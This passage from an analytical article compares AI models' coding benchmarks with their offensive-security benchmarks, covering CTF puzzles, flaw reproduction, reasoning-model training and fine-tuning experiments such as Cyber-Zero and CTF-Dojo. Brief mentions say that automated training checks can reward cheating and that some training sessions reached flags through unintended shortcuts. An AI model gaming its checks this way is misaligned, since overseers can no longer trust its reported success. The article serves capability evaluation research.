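| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0.89 |
| CTF-Archive | SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0.88 |
| Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0.56 |
| Irregular's network attack tests | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 1.00 |

The upper rows and the Irregular row fit the prediction. OpenAI's cyber ranges don't fit, since the prediction places them near the bottom, possibly because the overlap depends on which coding test is used. A cyber range has little in common with repairing a Python project, but both a range and Terminal-Bench require a model to operate a computer by typing commands.

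None of these figures is strong evidence, because few models have scores on both tests and the scores in the CyberGym comparison are close to that benchmark's ceiling. CAISI's comparison of CVE-Bench and Cybench is the cleanest, but it depends mostly on one model, gpt-oss.

The two scores in the first row may be linked by the way they are defined. Compagna (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra in Codex produced working code on 82.1% of tasks and secure code on 34.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and 36.9%, Claude Opus 5 73.7% and 32.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.6% and 20.1%. If code must work before it can count as secure, a model that programs better will score higher on security even if it knows no more about security. The share of each model's working solutions that were also secure would be a better measure of security skill. On that assumption, the share is 44% for Opus 5, 42% each for Fable 5.1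 and Astra, and 30% for Sol. The rank correlation with working code is 1 for the original security scores and 0.4 for these shares.

Comparing Sol with Astra gives some support to the prediction. Astra's odds of writing working code were 2.2 times Sol's, and its odds of writing secure code, the security measure closest to coding, were 2.1 times Sol's. On Irregular's attack tests, Astra's odds were at least 3.5 times Sol's. This is only one pair of models, and the same gain in skill may change the odds by different amounts on different tests.

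SEC-bench tests models on both patching and reproducing software flaws. Lee and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 80 flaws. Across the nine combinations, patching and reproduction scores have a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the best combination patched 33.8% of the flaws and reproduced only 12.5%. The correlation is slightly below Epoch AI's median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, but the nine combinations are far from independent because they share the same three models and three scaffolds.

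CyberBench looks like the best chance for a larger test, because Vals AI lists 48 models on it and used the same minimal scaffold, mini-swe-agent, for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team also uses mini-swe-agent for its default ranking. In Vals AI's coding table from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. On CyberBench the order of these three is reversed, with Sol at 76.3%, DeepSeek at 72.9% and Opus 5 at 65.4%.

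Refusals probably explain much of this reversal, because Vals AI counts them as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in a version marked "CVP", which presumably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for approved security researchers. If refusals lowered Opus 5's score by as much, it would rank first without them instead of 32nd. GPT-6 Astra is 45th, below much smaller models. The top three coding scores are within a point of each other, so their order means little. CyberBench's headline score combines patching and reproduction, so it can't be used to tell whether patching follows coding more closely than reproduction does.

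The prediction about cryptography is the hardest to check. Zhang and colleagues' full table of Cybench results covers eight models and 40 puzzles. If the puzzles were spread evenly over six categories, each category would have fewer than seven, and solving one more would raise a model's score in that category by 15 points.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared how models perform on security tasks with and without source code. OpenAI's coding model Codex 5.3 scored 0.833 at judging whether a given function was vulnerable, measured by F1, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that were correct. When general models attacked five web applications without seeing the code, they found 4–8% of the 118 known flaws, or 10–19% with extra tools.

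That contrast is weaker support for the overlap idea than it seems, because the tests' scales are very different. Half the functions in the first test are harmless, so a model that flags every function scores 0.67. A lower average score also doesn't show how a test ranks the models. Dahiya and colleagues develop their own security models, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of general ones.

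### Models tuned for coding

If shared steps account for most of the link, a model trained specially on bug repair should also do well on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues tested three such models, SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B. All three had been tuned to solve SWE-bench tasks in the OpenHands scaffold, which this CyberGym test also used. None reproduced more than 2.0% of the flaws, while Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym and SWE-bench measure complementary skills.

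The result suggests that skill at SWE-bench isn't enough for CyberGym, but it doesn't show that coding training is useless for security. The three models are small, at 32 billion parameters each, and their weaker general ability could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues didn't include scores for the same models before tuning, so the effect of the training is unclear. If the untuned models scored 0.5%, for example, coding training would have quadrupled their success rate.

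OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, reproduced only about 2.5% of the flaws, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. The tuned models' near-zero scores might have similar causes. Experiments such as Cyber-Zero, which trains models on security puzzles, can separate the effects of training and model size.

A different kind of test supports the same conclusion, with similar gaps. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 models pairs of functions from real software, one from before a security fix and one from after. Models had to choose one from each pair, so random guessing scores 0.5. Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, first without mention of security and then with a request for the more secure version.

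Without the hint, scores in C and C++ ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large to 0.88 for GLM-5. The two models sold specifically for coding, Qwen3 Coder Next (0.64) and Codestral (0.68), both ranked in the bottom four, as they did in Java. Codestral was also the only model that did worse with the hint, scoring 0.61 in C and C++. The rankings in the two language groups correlate at 0.96, so the low positions aren't just noise.

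Damie and colleagues take this as a sign that optimizing a model for code doesn't necessarily make it good at recognising secure code. Their data support this, but they don't show that coding training does harm. Codestral beat Mistral Large, a larger general model from the same company, by 0.20 in C and C++ and by 0.16 in Java without the hint. The table has no general Qwen model to compare with Qwen3 Coder Next. The top models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also strong at coding, though their developers don't sell them only for that.

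TOSSS is also quite different from hacking. The model chooses the safer of two functions without running, revising or attacking any code, and it may recognise a published fix from its training data. Damie and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognise secure code is unlikely to write it. That seems plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the model can exploit a flaw.

### A shared skill or the same measurement twice

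Coding ability may help with hacking because the two kinds of task overlap. Someone who attacks open-source software has to read unfamiliar code, run it and learn from failures, so a model that improves at those steps also becomes a better attacker. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that models with higher CyberGym scores also do better at real work. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 current projects for unknown flaws, without descriptions of what to look for. GPT-5, which had the higher CyberGym score, found 22 confirmed new flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 7. Because the comparison covers only two models, GPT-5's greater general ability explains the result equally well.

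Overlap can also mean that an evaluator has counted one result twice. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI includes NL2Bash, a test of translating plain instructions into terminal commands. Those commands are useful in security work, but a coding index could reasonably include the test too. If a model improves on both NL2Bash and a coding test, the two gains are hardly separate evidence that its coding and hacking skills are linked.

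The difference matters most for the steps the tests don't share. A government that relies on coding scores might correctly predict which models can reproduce a known flaw but be wrong about which can build an exploit or cross a network. ExploitBench illustrates the risk, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview tied at its first stage but only Mythos Preview completed the last. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, which were weaker on AISI's ranges than on AISI's short tasks, suggest the same risk.

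An evaluator can separate the two meanings by scoring each step. If models with equal scores on locating and running code still differ in how often they build an exploit, and their coding scores predict that difference, the link goes beyond the steps the tasks share. ExploitBench's tiers allow this comparison, but too few of its models have published coding scores. Three have Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores in a single table, where GPT-5.5 ranks first, Opus 4.7 second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third. They ranked the same way on triggering flaws in ExploitBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control most often. The models differ by one to four flaws out of 41, so either order could be due to chance.

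## The shift to reasoning models

Coding and hacking tests also both have answers that a program can check. SWE-bench runs a project's own tests, and a CTF evaluator compares the submitted flag with the correct one. Since late 2024, developers have openly used checks like these to train models as well as to test them. If this training improved both skills at the same time, the two sets of scores would rise together even if neither skill helped the other.

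### How reasoning training works

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI (2024) released the first such models in September 2024 and says it trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

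The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward r, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so training works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

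Code tests and flags suit this training method because a developer can score millions of attempts automatically and build new problems from old bug fixes and past competitions. Flags are stricter than tests, because a model can't produce a random secret string by accident, while faulty tests sometimes accept incomplete code. Neither check shows how the model succeeded, so training can also reward cheating. Other parts of coding and security work are harder to score automatically, such as judging whether a program is well designed or which of fifty reported flaws matters most.

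Reasoning models also think for longer before they answer. In a study of hacking tasks, described below, GPT-4o took 18 seconds on average to answer and OpenAI's o1-preview took 77. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they think.

### Did both curves bend in late 2024?

AISI starts both its cyber trend and its software trend in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the two doubling times are close. But AISI chose that starting point without comparing it with other dates, so neither trend is evidence that the growth rate changed then.

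Hacking scores probably rose faster after reasoning models arrived. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and that most models were still below 25% in late 2024. If we take 25% as the late-2024 figure, the odds of success tripled during 2024 and then rose about fourteenfold in the next year. Scaffolds also improved in that year, which may explain some of the gain.

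Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates when progress in general ability accelerated. It fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on Epoch AI's general index between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between the lines. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning model came out.

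*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found much the same for METR's time horizons. The post first placed the break in February or March 2024. It then repeatedly removed data points at random and re-estimated the date. The median estimate was late April 2024, and 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May. The post also notes that several models without a chain of thought were already on the faster trend.

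### What a break date chosen afterwards is worth

An analyst who tests many dates for a break will often find one by chance. If there is no break and the analyst tests ten independent dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will look significant about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates aren't independent, so testing 5,000 candidate dates is equivalent to running far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but still more than one.

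Epoch AI allowed for this in part by penalising the two-line model for its extra parameters. The two-line model still did better than a single line in about 80% of resampled datasets on the stricter of Epoch AI's two criteria. That is fair evidence that progress sped up at some point. But Epoch AI didn't compare the two-line model with a smooth curve, which would represent a gradual acceleration with no break date.

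The date itself is weaker evidence, partly because of how the fit works. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, which rules out a sudden jump. Its later analysis of the same index, from September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, Epoch AI puts the reasoning line at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises by about 14.2 points a year and the other by about 6.4. Traced backwards, the lines therefore meet

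$$\frac{4.7}{14.2 - 6.4} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in February 2024. If reasoning models caused a jump and a faster trend in September 2024, a fit that doesn't allow jumps would tend to place the break several months too early. An estimate of April 2024 is therefore compatible with a real change in September.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data on four measures, none of them a hacking test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, though several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, an index based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning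 hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a break. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The strongest case against a late-2024 break comes from the non-reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, almost no gain in a year. GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025. That is a gain of 11 points in a year, not far below the reasoning models' 14. The dates in this comparison were also chosen after the fact, and each score is uncertain by several points, but it suggests that something other than reasoning models sped up progress in early 2024.

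One candidate is reinforcement learning without long chains of thought. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected Anthropic had trained it this way. METR's figures fit this idea, since the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a software horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview.

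The agreement between the general index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both may reflect a shared measurement artefact, because developers and evaluators shape benchmarks around existing models. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overestimate some models.

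*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 that could help test the role of reinforcement learning. It attributes the fast pace of progress to rapid growth in spending on this training, which started as a small share of the total and can't keep growing as fast once that share is large. If coding and hacking scores slowed at the same time, that would be better evidence of a common cause than a single bend in 2024. The general index showed no slowdown up to June 2026.

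Even a single jump in both skills would change how strongly their scores correlate. The earlier example had eight model generations and independent noise of half a doubling. If both skills also jumped by two doublings after the fourth generation, they would have a residual correlation of about 0.5 after subtracting a straight line over time, even though they are otherwise unrelated. METR's software horizon rose by about two doublings from GPT-4o (9 minutes) to o1 (39 minutes). Fitting reasoning models and earlier models separately can remove this effect, but it leaves even fewer models in each group.

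### GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 against their reasoning successors

Comparing a model with its reasoning successor avoids having to find a break date. The best-documented comparison on hacking tasks is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. It tests models on 14 flaws that the organisers of AIxCC, a US government contest for automated security tools, had planted in a copy of the Nginx web server. The organisers had only recently published the flaws, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training.

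For each flaw, the model received the source files containing it, the test program's code and a type of memory error, and had to write an input that triggered that error. If it failed, it received the result, criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to five times in each of three rounds. The task is similar to CyberGym's but easier, because the model doesn't have to search the codebase.

The table sets these results beside METR's software horizons, measured on its older task suite, and Epoch AI's general index.

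| Model | Reasoning? | Nginx flaws triggered (of 14) | METR software horizon | General ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 9 min | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | no | 6 | 19 min | 130 |
| o1-preview | yes | 13 | 22 min | 136 |
| o1-mini | yes | 1 | – | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | no | 7 | 30 min | 134 |
| o1 | yes | 9 | 39 min | 143 |
| o3-mini | yes | 10 | – | 141 |
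| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 10 | 56 min | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 7 | – | 138 |
| o3 | yes | – | 91 min | 147 |

o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws, the 92.85% success rate that the paper reports in its abstract. (One figure caption gives it nearly 65%, which contradicts the results table and may be left over from an earlier draft.) GPT-4o triggered five. Two equally good models would differ by that much in o1-preview's favour only about 0.2% of the time, so the gain is probably real.

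Triggering one of the flaws required a web address of more than 2,000 characters beginning with a particular folder name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right folder but never made the address long enough. The better model, o1-preview, made it about 6,800 characters long and triggered the error.

Reasoning training alone doesn't explain the scores, however. o1-mini, which came out on the same day as o1-preview and scores slightly higher on the general index, triggered one flaw, the fewest of any model. The full o1 triggered four fewer flaws than o1-preview, though a gap that size could be due to chance.

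Six models in the table have both a hacking score and a METR horizon, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.66. Without o1-preview, the other five models are in the same order on both. But they were also first released in that order, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the match may only reflect the shared time trend.

OpenAI's own tests show an odd result for the step from o1-preview to o1. With 12 attempts per puzzle, OpenAI reported these success rates on its original CTF set, alongside SWE-bench Verified:

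| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 50% | 46% |
| University CTF | 25% | 13% |
| Professional CTF | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Hacking scores fell and the coding score stayed level, while the general index rose by 7 points, which is about half a year of progress at the reasoning models' pace. METR's software horizon also rose, from 22 minutes to 39 minutes. On these figures, whether coding moved with hacking depends on the coding test used.

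In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), o1-preview solved 11 beginner hacking puzzles from InterCode-CTF that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. To save money, the researchers ran o1-preview only on the puzzles GPT-4 Turbo had not solved. This meant a second attempt could only add successes, so rerunning GPT-4 Turbo might have produced part of the same gain.

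DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a cleaner pair because they share a base model and were released 25 days apart. Epoch AI estimates that R1's added training used about 18% as much computing power as V3's whole training. From V3 to R1, METR's software horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, and the general index rose from 133 to 140. The confidence intervals for the two horizons overlap widely (9 to 34 minutes and 13 to 51). A March 2025 update of V3, still without reasoning, reached 23 minutes, so ordinary improvements produced a gain about half as large.

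CAISI published Cybench and CVE-Bench scores for R1 but not for the original V3, so the two models' hacking scores can't be compared. R1's coding scores also vary with the tester. DeepSeek reported that R1 was comparable on SWE-bench Verified to o1, which OpenAI scored at about 41%, while CAISI measured R1 at 25.4%.

All of these scores are low by current standards. The best models of 2026 solve every puzzle in Anthropic's Cybench subset. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%.

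### The same model at low and high effort

Comparing the same model at low and high effort settings leaves fewer confounds, because its release date, training data and parameters stay the same. If more thinking raised coding and hacking scores by similar amounts in many models, thinking time would be one driver of both.

No published system card or study seems to report both cyber and coding scores by effort level for the same model. The closest results come from separate tests. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark in which a model must find vulnerabilities by predicting inputs that trigger them, ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold at three effort levels. Each reported figure covers 60 trials.

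| Effort | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

Compared with low effort, high effort multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 with feedback and by 3.1 without it. With feedback, almost all the improvement came from fewer failures in constructing the input, which fell from 32 to 23. Navigation failures, the other type *SWE-Test* counts, hardly changed. More thinking may therefore help mostly with constructing the input, the part of the task that differs from bug repair.

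In Cursor's coding results, mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual at low effort and 91.2% at the highest. That multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, which is within the range of the GLM-5.1 results. But those results come from a different model and different tests, and about 9 points of Opus 4.8's score at the highest setting depended on access to published fixes.

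The samples are also small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 38%, an evaluator needs about 190 trials at each setting, three times as many as *SWE-Test* ran. Comparing the size of the gain in coding with the gain in hacking would require even more trials.

Average scores can also hide what changes between effort settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on agentic benchmarks and found that models at higher effort often failed tasks they had solved at lower effort, even when their total score rose. It also found that models at higher effort approached tasks differently instead of simply thinking for longer. Suppose a model at high effort solves 20 new tasks but fails 10 it had solved before. Its total rises by 10, but 30 results have changed. Evaluators who want to know whether effort helps coding and hacking in the same way should therefore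 publish the results for each task.

More thinking doesn't help with every security task. *DefenderBench* (2025) tested models on tasks that include repairing flawed code and taking over machines in a simulated network, and found that reasoning models did no better overall than their non-reasoning counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, scored 78.4 with it, the best result among the reasoning models. On the network task, it took over every machine in every run, so that task could not show a benefit from thinking.

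Published comparisons between models mostly use the highest effort settings. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports o1's results at maximum thinking time unless otherwise stated, and CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and Claude Opus 4.6 at "max". These results combine the effects of training and longer thinking. Comparing the same model at low and high effort isolates the effect of longer thinking, because the model has had the same reinforcement learning at both settings.

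### What else changed with reasoning models

Epoch AI uses the label "reasoning" for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning, and models that generate a chain of thought. Its September 2026 trend counts every model after GPT-4.5 as reasoning, so from March 2025 the label shows only that a model is recent.

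Tool use also improved. OpenAI says that o3 and o4-mini use tools inside their chains of thought, for example to search the web or run Python code. That would help with both software projects and CTF puzzles, so the gain from o1 to o3 can't be credited to reasoning alone. But better tool use can't explain o1-preview's Nginx result, because that model couldn't call tools. Ristea and Mavroudis had to read its answers from ordinary messages and run the inputs themselves.

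Newer models can also work for longer, through larger context windows and techniques such as compaction, which OpenAI credited for much of its models' later gains on hacking tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post about METR suggests that a growing share of the data in pre-training and later training is about software engineering. This would raise coding scores directly, and hacking scores to the extent that hacking depends on reading and writing code.

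GPT-4.5 helps to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of release date. OpenAI (2025) released it four weeks after o3-mini and described it as its largest model yet, with more pre-training than GPT-4o but similar methods afterwards. GPT-4.5 triggered seven of the 14 Nginx flaws and GPT-4o triggered five, so more pre-training may also help with hacking. The smaller o3-mini triggered ten and cost $8 to run, compared with $327 for GPT-4.5. If o3-mini and GPT-4.5 were equally good, o3-mini would still lead by at least this much about 22% of the time, so 14 flaws are too few to show that reasoning training made the difference.

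## Experiments that train one skill and test the other

GPT-4.5 and o3-mini came out four weeks apart, but they differ in size, data and training method, so a gap between their hacking scores has several possible causes. Researchers can rule out most of these by training a copy of an open-weight model further on either coding or hacking, then testing the original and the copy on the other skill. The two models are otherwise identical, so a difference in their scores must come from the added training or from chance. No other kind of evidence on coding and hacking varies one skill on purpose. OpenAI's Codex models come close, since OpenAI builds them from its general models, but outsiders don't know what the extra training contained.

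The experiment should show how far the untrained skill moves for a given gain in the trained one. If p is a test score and the change runs from the original model to the tuned copy, the transfer from coding to hacking is

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta \ln\frac{p_{\text{hack}}}{1-p_{\text{hack}}}}{\Delta \ln\frac{p_{\text{code}}}{1-p_{\text{code}}}}$$

If coding training raises a coding score from 20% to 40% and a hacking score from 10% to 13%, τ is about 0.3. In the deep reading, one ability drives both scores, so τ would be near 1 if both scores rise equally steeply with ability. In the contingent reading, τ would be near 0. It can also be negative if narrow training damages other skills. Calculating τ requires both scores from before and after training, but most of the studies below report only the hacking scores.

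### Cyber-Zero's simulated hacking sessions

Recordings of AI agents solving CTF puzzles are scarce, partly because organisers often take the puzzles' servers down after a competition, but contestants do publish written solutions. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 6,188 of these writeups to simulate agent sessions, leaving out writeups from the competitions that supply their test puzzles.

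In each simulation, one copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played a contestant who knew only the puzzle's description and files. A second copy, which could read the writeup and the flag, played the computer's terminal. It made up plausible output for each command and gave a short hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept sessions that reached the correct flag and passed format checks, and trained on the 9,464 that were short enough.

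The models were then tested on 323 puzzles in EnIGMA+, a scaffold for security tasks. The easiest 91 came from InterCode-CTF, 192 from NYU CTF Bench and 40 from Cybench. Each model had one attempt per puzzle.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% | 1.7 |
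| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.9% | 25.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

Every model improved, and the gain doesn't clearly depend on model size. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved results about as much as replacing it with the untuned 32-billion-parameter version.

It is unclear how much of the gain is hacking skill. Zhuo and colleagues wrote the simulated sessions in the format of EnIGMA, the scaffold that EnIGMA+ extends, so the models practised the test software's commands and layout along with the security work. A control group tuned on the same number of non-security sessions in that format would separate the effect of learning the software from the effect of learning security skills.

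### SWE-agent-LM before and after security training

Cyber-Zero also reports results for SWE-agent-LM, a pair of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters tuned for software engineering. Before any security training, the smaller model solved none of the 323 puzzles and the larger one solved 12.7%, compared with 10.8% and 23.2% for untuned Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

Zhuo and colleagues found in the smaller model's runs that it was failing to follow basic instructions. They concluded that it had severely overfitted to software engineering, learning the form of its training tasks so closely that it couldn't handle anything else. They infer that debugging skills don't transfer to cybersecurity, which needs more exploration and specialised tools.

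Converting the 32-billion-parameter models' percentages back into puzzles solved gives a more detailed picture.

| Model (32B) | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before security tuning | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| SWE-agent-LM, before security tuning | 31 | 8 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5, after security tuning | 65 | 19 | 6 | 90 |
| SWE-agent-LM, after security tuning | 65 | 13 | 7 | 85 |

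The gap of 34 puzzles before security tuning is too large to be chance, but 31 of them are beginners' puzzles. Both models scored close to zero on the two harder sets, so a loss could hardly show up on them.

Security tuning then narrowed the gap from 34 puzzles to 5. The two 7-billion-parameter models each ended up solving about 54 puzzles, although one had started at 35 and the other at zero. The models probably still had the abilities that hacking needs after software training, but couldn't use them in an unfamiliar scaffold. If software training had erased those abilities, two passes of security tuning over 9,464 sessions would probably not have restored them so fully.

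Evidence from coding supports this. In its report on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team describes training models on sessions from one coding scaffold and testing them in others (Qwen, 2026). The gains carried over poorly even though the task was still bug repair. A software-tuned model that fails in a security scaffold may therefore be failing because the scaffold is unfamiliar.

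The identity of the comparison model is also in some doubt. SWE-agent-LM started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, Qwen's coding model, but Cyber-Zero labels the comparison model Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general one. A later paper by the same researchers lists the same scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. If the later label is right, both models share a base and the drop comes from software tuning alone. Otherwise, the drop also reflects Qwen's own coding specialisation.

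Even so, this is a better test than CyberGym's, which had no untuned versions of its coding-tuned models for comparison. Software tuning presumably raised SWE-agent-LM's coding scores, so τ is negative for these models in this scaffold.

### CTF-Dojo and unix-ctf

In the later paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated terminal with real ones. They packaged 658 past puzzles so that the software runs, let DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempt them, and kept 486 successful sessions for training.

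| Qwen3 model | Untuned | CTF-Dojo (486 sessions) | Cyber-Zero (9,464 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest model gained almost as much with a twentieth of the data. The 486 sessions probably didn't teach it much new security knowledge. They may mostly have taught it to use what it already knew, although its score was still rising almost linearly as Zhuo and colleagues added sessions. The two columns may not be strictly comparable, because the untuned scores are identical to Cyber-Zero's, which came from single attempts, while the CTF-Dojo paper describes sampling three attempts per puzzle.

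*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises a different objection, that CTF-Dojo checks only whether a session produced the flag, so sessions that found it through an unintended shortcut enter the training data too. A model trained on CTF-Dojo may also have practised some of CAISI's test already, because CTF-Dojo's puzzles come from pwn.college, the Arizona State University platform that probably supplied CAISI's CTF-Archive.

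*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead of recorded sessions. It generated puzzles that each hid a flag with one feature of the Unix operating system, such as a file's extended attributes, where an ordinary search of the file's contents won't find it. Each practice machine held eight flags so that few groups of attempts would fail completely. Qwen3 8B's success rate on 15 skills kept out of training rose from 11.6% to 43.6%.

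After this training, the model solved 32 of the 100 InterCode-CTF puzzles. Zhuo and colleagues found that the same model solved 38 of 91 without this training, but they used their own scaffold, so the two totals can't be compared. Bradway and colleagues stress that training changed which puzzles the model solved, with the largest gain in forensics.

They also argue that knowing Unix and being able to program are separate skills. They had a small OpenAI model sort the tasks in existing benchmarks, and those requiring real Unix knowledge rarely made up more than 30% of a benchmark, even in Cybench and NYU CTF Bench. Most of the rest were programming or simple combinations of shell commands. If that is right, CTF benchmarks contain a lot of programming, and coding training ought to help with them. SWE-agent-LM's failure then looks even more like a problem with the scaffold. However, the classification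 comes from one model without calibration, and the researchers had an interest in the result because they built unix-ctf to fill the gap they describe.

### Coding models tested on security tasks

Larger coding models have no matched untuned version with hacking scores, so they allow comparisons but not experiments. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters built for writing and reasoning about code, with three larger open-weight models. Meta scored Cybench at pass@10. On ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, it measured the share of intermediate steps each model completed, and gave the model the answer to any step it failed.

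| Model | Cybench | Hack The Box steps | Exploits for compiled programs | Cyber knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 25.0% | 41.0% | 1 of 12 | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.0% | 53.7% | 2 of 12 | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 41.9% | 2 of 12 | 61.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.5% | 54.2% | 1 of 12 | 70.5% |

On Cybench, CWM matched Qwen3-Coder, a coding model with 480 billion parameters. Meta says CWM beats open-weight models of its size on software engineering benchmarks and is competitive with larger ones. CWM therefore does well for its size in both areas, as we would expect if coding skill carried over to cyber tasks. But it had the lowest score on the Hack The Box steps, and no model took over any machine. The models solved between 7 and 11 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, and chance could easily produce a spread that small.

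Meta's set-up, which limited each attempt to 15 minutes and two basic tools, may also have held the scores down. CAISI measured 49.5% for gpt-oss on Cybench, far above Meta's 27.5% from ten attempts. Some of gpt-oss-120b's failures were what Meta calls soft refusals, in which the model described a strategy but didn't carry it out.

Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. In Qwen's report, it scores about the same on SWE-bench Verified as two much larger open-weight models, but its security results differ sharply from theirs.

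| Test | Qwen3-Coder-Next | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenHands scaffold) | 71.3 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 79.0 |
| Identifying attack techniques | 44.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 85.5 |
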